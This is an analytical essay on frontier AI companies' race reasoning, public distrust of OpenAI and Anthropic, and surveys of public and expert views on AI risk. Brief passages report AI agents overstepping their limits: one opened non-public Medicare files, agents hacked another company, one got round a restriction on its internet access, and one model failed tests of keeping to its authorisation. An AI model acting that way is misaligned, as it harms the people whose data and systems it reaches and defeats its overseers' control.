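Insiders have different rivals in mind. According to Sun, a worried Anthropic researcher may reason that if Anthropic quit, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. Amodei's essays also mention authoritarian governments, and he insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to protect that lead.

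*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of ignoring what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence and others see a threat and arm themselves too. In the arithmetic, this would raise *a* and might also raise r_other by making the rival less careful. The Chinese reaction to his September essay fits this pattern. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

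The China argument also depends on how close the race is. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, so American companies could fall behind if they slowed down. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for that. If he is right, American companies have time to be careful, and the danger of losing to China is a weak reason to hurry.

#### Is the argument self-serving?

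The argument implies that people with well-paid, exciting jobs should keep them. This doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check it more carefully than usual. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post advising against working at frontier companies, argues that the pressure to advance AI can distort everything employees "think, do, and say". It also argues that most of the companies' safety work enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems. If so, a safety researcher could add to *a* while believing she was only reducing r_us.

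Employees at many AI companies also seem to think their employer would use power better than whoever would replace it, which worries a commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*. If three companies each joined for this reason, and everyone involved believed they were helping, but each company was exactly as careful as the rival it feared, then each would add 2 points of risk and remove none. The total would rise from 20 to 26 percent.

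The same commenter still calls the reasoning sensible for people who know that their company will use its power well. Several companies could also be right at once, because each could be safer than some less careful company that would take its place, even though they can't all be the safest. This defence is weaker when Anthropic's staff fear being replaced by OpenAI and OpenAI's staff fear being replaced by Anthropic.

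In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours argues that people working on safety have better access at these companies to the systems and colleagues they need, that some of these roles are among the most valuable jobs available, and that a responsible company could do a great deal of good. One employee has only a tiny effect on which company wins the race, but she also speeds it up only a little. The ratio between these effects is what matters, and it probably differs a lot between someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour and someone who makes them more capable.

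#### Whether it is really inevitable

The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway may be the weakest part of the argument, because it is partly a prediction about what the people making the argument will do. An Anthropic researcher who assumes OpenAI will go ahead regardless is predicting the behavior of people who may be assuming the same about Anthropic. Sun points out that very few researchers can build frontier AI, which is why companies pay them so much. If most of them refused to build it, or their employers agreed to slow down, progress at the frontier would probably slow too.

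Company leaders came close to admitting this in September 2026. Amodei called for companies to coordinate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that the company would slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. If the leaders mean what they said, each is racing partly because the others are, and an agreement could leave all of them better off by their own standards.

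Such an agreement would be hard to reach. The companies fear that a pact among themselves could break antitrust law, and NDTV notes that some people expect rivals to cheat secretly. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". So the argument may still be sound for a single company that can't change what the others do, even if the industry as a whole could choose differently. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow development when needed, because they think commercial and national competition is "hard to escape".

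### Where insiders disagree

People with similar fears about AI have made different choices about whether to keep working at the companies building it. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives" and had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Hubinger, who also fears extinction, still works there. Others have stayed and urged their executives to pause. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped to announce a coalition of concerned staff, encouraged those who remain to ask how they can use their leverage.

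Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If alignment is too hard for even a careful company, then r_us is nearly as high as r_other, and there is little to gain from getting there first.

Many insiders may not accept that the danger is so great. One commenter on LessWrong called it "insane" that most staff don't take their own leaders' talk of extinction seriously, and the OpenAI employee replied that this was normal. The employee also said that many people who are very worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress, which would make this attitude common among staff.

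AI experts outside the companies are divided as well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, and advances since then may have changed some respondents' views of how far away AGI is.

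LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, according to Astral Codex Ten. He doesn't think he is building something that could kill everyone, so he doesn't need to argue that someone else would build it anyway.

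## Why many people distrust the companies

Almost nobody outside a frontier AI company can check whether its models are safe, or whether its leaders mean what they say. Outsiders judge the company instead, much as a patient who can't assess a diagnosis judges the doctor. Eiser and White (2005) use the same comparison in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, saying that people trust doctors who seem competent, share their concerns and say what they think.

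### How people trust what they can't check

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They argue that this willingness depends on how you see the other party in three respects:

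- *Ability* is competence in a particular area. A company may be excellent at training models and poor at keeping its agents contained.
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. A company that pursued profit at any cost would be keeping to a principle, but few people would credit it with integrity.

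Doubt about any one of a company's competence, honesty or concern for the public can undermine trust in it. For example, a competent and honest company might still not care what happens to the public.

People also differ in their general *propensity to trust*, which affects how they see strangers they know nothing about. This may explain why the daily AI users in Anthropic's survey trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did.

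Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. You can work with someone you don't trust if a third party will punish them for cheating. So people can use ChatGPT every week without trusting OpenAI, and those who want the government to regulate AI may want a way to use it without trusting anyone.

The model describes one person trusting another at work, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover millions of people trusting a company. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people know someone mainly through what others say, and benevolence to matter more later. Most people will never deal with Altman or Amodei, so they may stay at the early stage indefinitely, comparing the leaders' promises with news reports of what they did.

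Bad news also tends to affect trust more than good news does. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad items had much larger effects. The only good item that raised trust substantially described a board of local citizens with legal authority to shut the plant down. Slovic called this imbalance the *asymmetry principle*. Part of his explanation is that bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while safe operation is mostly uneventful.

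Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, but respondents also tended to interpret events in line with what they already thought. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they had trusted the nuclear or food industry beforehand. So a scandal at an AI company may confirm the suspicions of people who already disliked it and make less difference to its admirers. Slovic's and Poortinga and Pidgeon's results rest on what people said about their own trust, which may differ from how trust changes over years of real news.

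### OpenAI's nonprofit promise

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The public needed relatively little trust in the founders' good character to believe this, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under its nonprofit in 2019 and later planned to separate the two. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, OpenAI replaced that plan with a compromise in May 2025. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit would still control it. The change took effect that October. Board chair Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that its shares in the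 business were worth about $130 billion.

OpenAI says it made the change because building AI is expensive. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that is both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* also maintains that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit, and Taylor promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

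Whether the nonprofit controls OpenAI depends on what counts as control. Microsoft owns 27 percent of the corporation and other investors and employees own 47 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, which leaves about 26 percent for the nonprofit. The article says the nonprofit is formally in charge but describes OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The investors and employees who own about three quarters of the company will expect it to make money, whatever its founding documents require.

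The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed its new structure, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). In the campaign's view, the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. If the attorneys general enforce this rule, the public can rely on it without knowing anything about the directors' characters.

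#### What *Musk v. OpenAI* put on record

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that he had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

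The dispute about timing was over when Musk should have realised what was happening. He said he understood it only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company in its early years should have known much sooner (Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives both positions). Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer.

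Both sides have since claimed more than the jury found. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI says on its website that jurors found against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence" over several weeks, but doesn't mention that they ruled only on the deadline. Readers who later learn this might trust OpenAI's next statement a little less.

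We can learn more about what the founders wanted from the testimony and documents than from the verdict, though most of this evidence came from people with a stake in the result. According to WYSU (2026), OpenAI's lawyer told the court that in 2017 Musk wanted to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company with himself in charge, and that the other founders refused to hand control of AI to one person. In early 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla (IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Altman testified that Musk wanted his children to inherit control.

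If this account is right, Musk had himself been willing to give up the nonprofit mission he later sued over. His co-founders may have objected more to Musk being in charge than to the profits, so the account doesn't show that they were faithful to the mission.

Musk's lawyers tried to prove something like this from Brockman's private journal, which they obtained before the trial. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. By the time he testified, his stake was worth about $30 billion (Gulf News, *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of picking misleading snippets from the journal. It also reproduces a longer version of Musk's remarks from 2017, in which he discussed moving from a nonprofit to a conventional corporation.

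I don't find either side's claim of a pure motive convincing on this evidence. Brockman's private journal is unusually good evidence because he wasn't trying to impress anyone. But people can think about both money and a mission, and we can't tell from his question which he would have chosen if he'd had to give one up.

OpenAI also argued in its defence that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. This may be a good legal argument, but it helps much less with the public, because ordinary people don't read a founding announcement as they would a contract. Someone who heard in 2015 that OpenAI was a nonprofit, and now sees it preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, will probably feel that something changed.

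The trial also raised doubts about Altman's honesty. Musk's lawyers cited criticism from several former OpenAI figures, including Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, and Helen Toner, a former board member. They also pointed out that OpenAI does business with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, such as the fusion firm Helion. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* suggests all this may affect OpenAI's public image more lastingly than its legal position. While the restructuring mostly gave people reason to doubt OpenAI's benevolence, the testimony from people who had worked with Altman concerned his integrity.

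### The exit agreements

Outsiders learn about a company's integrity partly from people who have worked there. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign it.

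OpenAI had presented itself as unusually open, including in its name. Altman responded that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as busy executives do, but in that case he had failed to notice how his company was treating its staff. OpenAI released former employees from the promise within days.

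The agreements did more damage than an ordinary broken promise because, once people knew about them, former employees' silence was almost useless as evidence. Before May 2024, someone might have taken that silence as a sign that little was wrong. OpenAI's quick reversal of the agreements counts in its favour, but it came only after a journalist had found out about them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

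In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This pledge was one of the commitments that most distinguished it from its rivals. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

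The new condition follows from the argument that someone else will build it anyway. A person who accepts that argument can say that Anthropic kept its principle of reducing the danger and dropped a rule that no longer served that principle.

A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would set a company back, and the setback is greatest when competitors are close behind. In its original pledge, Anthropic told the public what it would do in that situation. Under the new one, its decision depends on what competitors do. Anthropic made the change openly, which is much better than breaking the pledge in secret, but anyone relying on its other voluntary commitments now has reason to ask whether it might drop those too if a rival were strong enough.

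### Money in elections

Company leaders have often asked for government regulation. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. But some of the industry's money in the 2026 election campaign has gone to opponents of such rules.

The largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It opposes state AI laws, arguing that differing rules would slow American companies and help China, so Congress should set one national standard instead.

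Congress had passed no general AI law when the group began its campaign, so blocking state laws meant having few binding rules, at least for a while. A person can sincerely want federal rules and oppose state ones, but someone who remembered Altman's testimony could reasonably wonder whether the industry wanted regulation only in forms unlikely to arrive soon. The money came from Brockman himself, not OpenAI, though few voters will distinguish between a company and its president.

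Anthropic spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This fits its public statements better, but it doesn't necessarily reassure people who dislike the industry's influence whichever way it is used. An opinion article in IPS Journal attributes distrust partly to technology leaders having grown rich enough to buy competitors, media outlets and even the politicians who are supposed to hold them accountable.

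### Forecasts of lost jobs

The statements that most damage public trust in the companies may be ones their leaders made honestly. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. Two months later Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some jobs, such as customer support, would disappear entirely.

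Amodei explained that the people making the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. His forecast should therefore make people rate his integrity higher. It probably makes them rate his benevolence lower, because most people will first ask why he keeps building something he expects to put them out of work. He answers that the technology will also cure diseases and make everyone richer, but to someone worried about next year's rent, those benefits are uncertain and still in the future.

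In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, Tangermann (2026) blames the industry for replacing an attractive story about less drudgery with "fearmongering" and out-of-touch remarks. He cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 71 percent of 3,488 American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, and only 5 percent expected it to create more. However, 64 percent already expected fewer jobs when Pew asked in August 2024, nine months before Amodei's forecast, so industry leaders may have added to the worry but didn't create most of it.

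Staying quiet might not have helped either. As the IPS Journal article points out, companies often sell AI to businesses by promising efficiency, which usually means needing fewer workers. If the companies had reassured the public while making this pitch to employers, people would have had a better reason to distrust them than they do now.

### The Medicare files

One of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed before telling the Australian government.

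OpenAI lacked the ability to keep its own agent out of files it shouldn't have opened, but its delay in telling the Australian government is a matter of integrity. A company may need time to work out what an agent did, and a hasty report can be wrong. But until the government knew, it couldn't investigate the access itself or close whatever gap the agent had used. OpenAI decided how long Australia would go without that information, although Australia bore much of the risk.

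People can forgive a company for an accident and still resent finding out about it late. The delay also makes later reassurances harder to believe, because people can no longer assume that silence means nothing has happened.

### Conduct that points the other way

The companies have also done things that cost them money and slowed them down. After its agents hacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after one agent got round a restriction on its internet access. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety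 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after dropping its formal pledge. Early in 2026, Anthropic also put business at risk by refusing to lift safeguards for the US government, which impressed some of the people Slingshot interviewed.

These decisions are better evidence than a mission statement, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been slower to make them. The shelved release seems to me the strongest example. OpenAI had a nearly finished product in a market where a few weeks can matter, and held it back because of its own tests.

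The pauses are more ambiguous. Most followed an incident, so they show that a company will stop after something has gone wrong, which is less reassuring than stopping beforehand. They were also short, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. A frightened reader may learn mainly that the models had become dangerous enough to need a pause. This is one way the asymmetry Slovic described could work in practice, since a responsible act can draw attention to the failure that made it necessary.

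The only good news that effectively raised trust in Slovic's study was a citizens' board with the power to close the plant. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Slovic's finding suggests that whether this reassures people may depend on whether the evaluators can stop a training run or only watch it.

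### How much of the distrust is about AI

Americans who distrust OpenAI may have followed the company's whole record, transferred their opinion of Facebook to it, or distrust anyone rich and powerful. No single survey separates these explanations, but several results help distinguish them.

The timing suggests that the episodes since 2024 have had only a modest effect on the public as a whole. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, according to the IPS Journal article, and Tangermann reports the same 52 percent for June 2026. On these figures, the whole net increase came before the exit agreements, the restructuring, the election spending and Anthropic's change of policy, which weakens Tangermann's conclusion that people trust AI less the more they see of it. Confidence in the companies, which is more relevant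 here, hardly changed between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and February 2026. Most people have probably never heard of the exit agreements. The record may matter more to journalists, politicians and the companies' own staff, who follow it and whose opinions eventually reach everyone else.

General dislike of large technology companies doesn't explain much of the distrust either. Voters in the Veleonis poll liked Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft far better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

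Social media could help explain why the same voters disliked Meta and X/xAI, which run social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic became known for chatbots, so any distrust of them that stems from social media must have come by association. People may have learned from Facebook to expect hidden harms from a free and useful product, and now expect the same of ChatGPT. In Gallup's survey, younger adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell by a third within a year. These adults grew up with social networks and are wary, but an old grievance about social media would not by itself produce such a sudden drop. Worry about finding a first job seems a more likely cause.

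Low confidence in institutions generally is a better-supported explanation. In the YouGov survey for Anthropic, AI companies ranked last for trust, but federal, state and local government did almost as badly. Most of the people who withheld trust from AI companies would have withheld it from almost any large institution on the list. Independent experts did much better, so the low trust did not extend to everyone. If we take government as the baseline, about 5 points of the distrust are specific to AI companies, although this is a crude measure because people distrust governments and companies for different reasons.

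The IPS Journal article argues that weak confidence in government is one cause of distrust in AI. People who can't judge a technology want to know that somebody competent is supervising it. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 39 percent of Americans trusted their government to do what is right. At least half did in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are also more excited about AI. This pattern fits the argument, but the article selected the four countries, and they differ from the United States in many other ways. For example, people in India may be more hopeful about AI because they expect it to raise incomes, and may trust their government more for unrelated reasons.

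The article also compares AI with genetically modified food. Only 27 percent of Americans considered such food safe in 2020, down from 37 percent in 2014, even though about 88 percent of surveyed scientists thought it was safe. This shows that distrust can grow without new evidence of harm. The comparison applies less well to AI because many of the people who build it say publicly that it is dangerous, and someone who distrusts the companies may be agreeing with those people.

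Party politics also has some effect, since Democrats and Republicans diverged between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. Over the same period, several technology leaders moved closer to President Trump, and Musk ran Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, which helped end Direct File, a popular government service for filing taxes online for free. The IPS Journal article uses this as an example of technology leaders weakening trust in the institutions that could have vouched for AI. Ending the service may also have given Democrats a reason to distrust the leaders themselves, one that has little to do with how their models behave.

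## How far apart the public and the experts are on risk

When pollsters ask AI experts and the public the same questions, the public usually gives the gloomier answers. The two groups are furthest apart on whether AI will benefit them and the country, and they nearly agree that the government won't regulate it strictly enough. It is hard to tell which group is more worried about human extinction, because pollsters have mostly asked them different questions.

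### Pew's paired survey

The most careful comparison comes from Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Because both groups answered the same questions within a few months, differences in wording or in the news can't explain much of the gap. The survey is two years old, though, and AI has changed a great deal since.

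| Answer | Public | AI experts | Gloomier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% | Public, by 52 points |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | Public, by 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% | Public, by 39 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% | Public, by 36 |
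| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% | Public, by 31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% | Public, by 25 |
| Extremely or very concerned about less human connection | 57% | 37% | Public, by 20 |
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% | Public, by 9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | Public, by 4 |
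| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% | Public, slightly |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | Experts, by 4 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | Experts, by 29 |

Only 17 percent of the public expected AI to be good for the country, but most of the rest didn't expect it to be bad. Thirty-five percent of the public expected it to be bad, 33 percent expected good and bad effects equally, and 16 percent weren't sure. Among experts, 15 percent expected it to be bad, so the gap in pessimism is 20 points, about half the gap in optimism.

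Much of the 52-point gap on personal benefit may not reflect disagreement. An AI researcher's skills are in demand and a call-centre worker's may soon not be, so both could be right about their own prospects. A third of the public also said they weren't sure, compared with 9 percent of experts. Among those who chose between benefit and harm, 36 percent of the public and 84 percent of experts expected to benefit.

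The gap on jobs is harder to explain in this way, because both groups were predicting the future of the same economy. But the public wasn't gloomier about every occupation. About three quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers. The public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, while experts were much more likely to expect them among truck drivers. This is probably because 51 percent of experts, but only 19 percent of the public, thought AI would already do a better job than professional drivers of driving people around. Since 62 percent of experts expected fewer truck drivers and 39 percent expected fewer jobs overall, at least 23 percent must have expected fewer truck drivers without expecting fewer jobs overall.

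Some truck drivers now share the experts' view of their job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old driver from Minnesota, who said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night.

The groups also had very different experiences with AI. Ninety-eight percent of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those users, 61 percent of the experts and 33 percent of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Seventy-nine percent of the experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of the public said they did.

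Men were more hopeful than women in both groups, especially among the experts, where 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall expert figure of 56 percent implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still almost three times the public's figure. Female experts were also more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom 22 percent expected a good effect. The high share of men among the experts therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

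Newer polls suggest the public has grown a little gloomier since 2024. In Pew's survey of June 2026, general concern about AI was almost unchanged, but the share expecting fewer jobs had risen by 7 points. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about half of the 5,023 adults surveyed thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected the opposite, little changed from March.

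There is no equally good update for the experts. The most recent figures come from the Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech, 48.5 percent of them expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. That is lower than Pew's 56 percent, but the question was different, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points. We shouldn't subtract the experts' 2024 figures from the public's 2026 figures, because the experts may have changed their minds too.

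### A smaller survey, mostly of Europeans

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry with 212 members of the public. They recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website for finding survey participants. The results can't be generalised to any country because this was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach. Most respondents were European, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology, although Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between them and the rest of that group.

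In this survey, 83 percent of the public and 46 percent of practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society. For the longer term, the figures were 77 and 51 percent. The survey included only 76 practitioners, so the 5-point difference in their answers amounts to about four people, too few to conclude that practitioners are more pessimistic about the future than about the present.

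Both groups in Loakman and Lin's survey were far more negative than Pew's. In Pew's survey, 15 percent of experts and 35 percent of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, which is 36 and 42 points lower than Loakman and Lin's figures. Yet the gap between the groups was similar, at 26 points compared with Pew's 20. The surveys differed in their participants, their answer scales and how far ahead they asked people to look. These differences seem to have affected the overall level of pessimism much more than the gap. I would therefore use Loakman and Lin's survey as some evidence that the gap exists outside the United States, and ignore its absolute levels.

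Loakman and Lin also asked people which areas of life AI helps more than it harms. Fifty-six percent of the public and 21 percent of practitioners couldn't name any. Both groups were most negative about AI's effect on the reliability of information, which fits Pew's finding that experts and the public are about equally worried about inaccurate information.

The public and practitioners also differed over training data. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, mostly without asking the people who made them. Ninety percent of the public opposed letting companies do this with publicly available material without explicit consent, as did 64 percent of practitioners, even though the practice is common in their own field. Only 4 percent of the public were in favour, compared with 31 percent of practitioners. Evidence may eventually settle disagreements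 about AI's effect on jobs, but people could agree on every fact about training data and still disagree about whether companies should have to ask permission.

### Extinction

The AI Impacts survey is the largest source on researchers' views on existential risk. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio. A year earlier the median had been 5 percent.

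Although the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, which suggests a modest change of opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1, 5 or 10 percent, and the median is the answer of the person in the middle, so a small shift in opinion can double it. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If a few more in every hundred had answered 5 percent instead, the median would probably still have been 5 percent.

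People also tend to drop the result's qualifications when they repeat it. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he summarises the median researcher's view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His summary leaves out permanent loss of control, which the question also covered.

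Pollsters rarely ask the public to estimate the risk as a percentage, and the shares they report depend heavily on wording. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent called extinction likely, while 73 percent in Quinnipiac's were concerned about human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the Politico poll, in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Its headline overstates the result, because many of the 63 percent saw only a moderate risk.

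Expert surveys aren't directly comparable with each other either, because they ask about different disasters over different periods.

- The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, once ran a tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 percent, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions.
- IDM's main subject is a panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This seems far more alarming, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.
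- More than four in ten of the researchers in the Cybernews survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Extinction | This century | Near 3% |
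| AI researchers, Cybernews | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than 4 in 10 gave at least 10% |
| MIT's expert panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Registered voters, The Argument | Extinction | No date | 27% called it likely |

Journalists can easily confuse these periods. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which has only about four years left. The article itself gives the correct period.

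We can still make one rough comparison between voters and researchers. If "likely" means better than even, then 27 percent of voters put the chance of extinction above 50 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, only 26 percent of researchers gave a figure of 25 percent or more, and most of those were probably well short of 50. The researchers were also estimating a broader event than extinction. So a larger share of voters than of researchers may well expect extinction. We can't infer the typical voter's estimate from this, because someone who doesn't call extinction likely might put the chance at 40 percent or at zero.

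The Forecasting Research Institute has a better way to compare the groups: it asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the general public for the same numerical predictions and measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg calls the institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of to predict AI's future. Bloomberg's own view is that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though it finds the odds disturbingly high. The institute may never be able to score forecasts of a catastrophe directly, but it can check which group best predicts shorter-term developments in AI, which would give some reason to prefer that group's estimate.

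The public and researchers do seem to agree that people misusing AI are a more pressing danger than AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents, by 52 to 33 percent. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9 percent of researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2 percent named effects on society, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies, and fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

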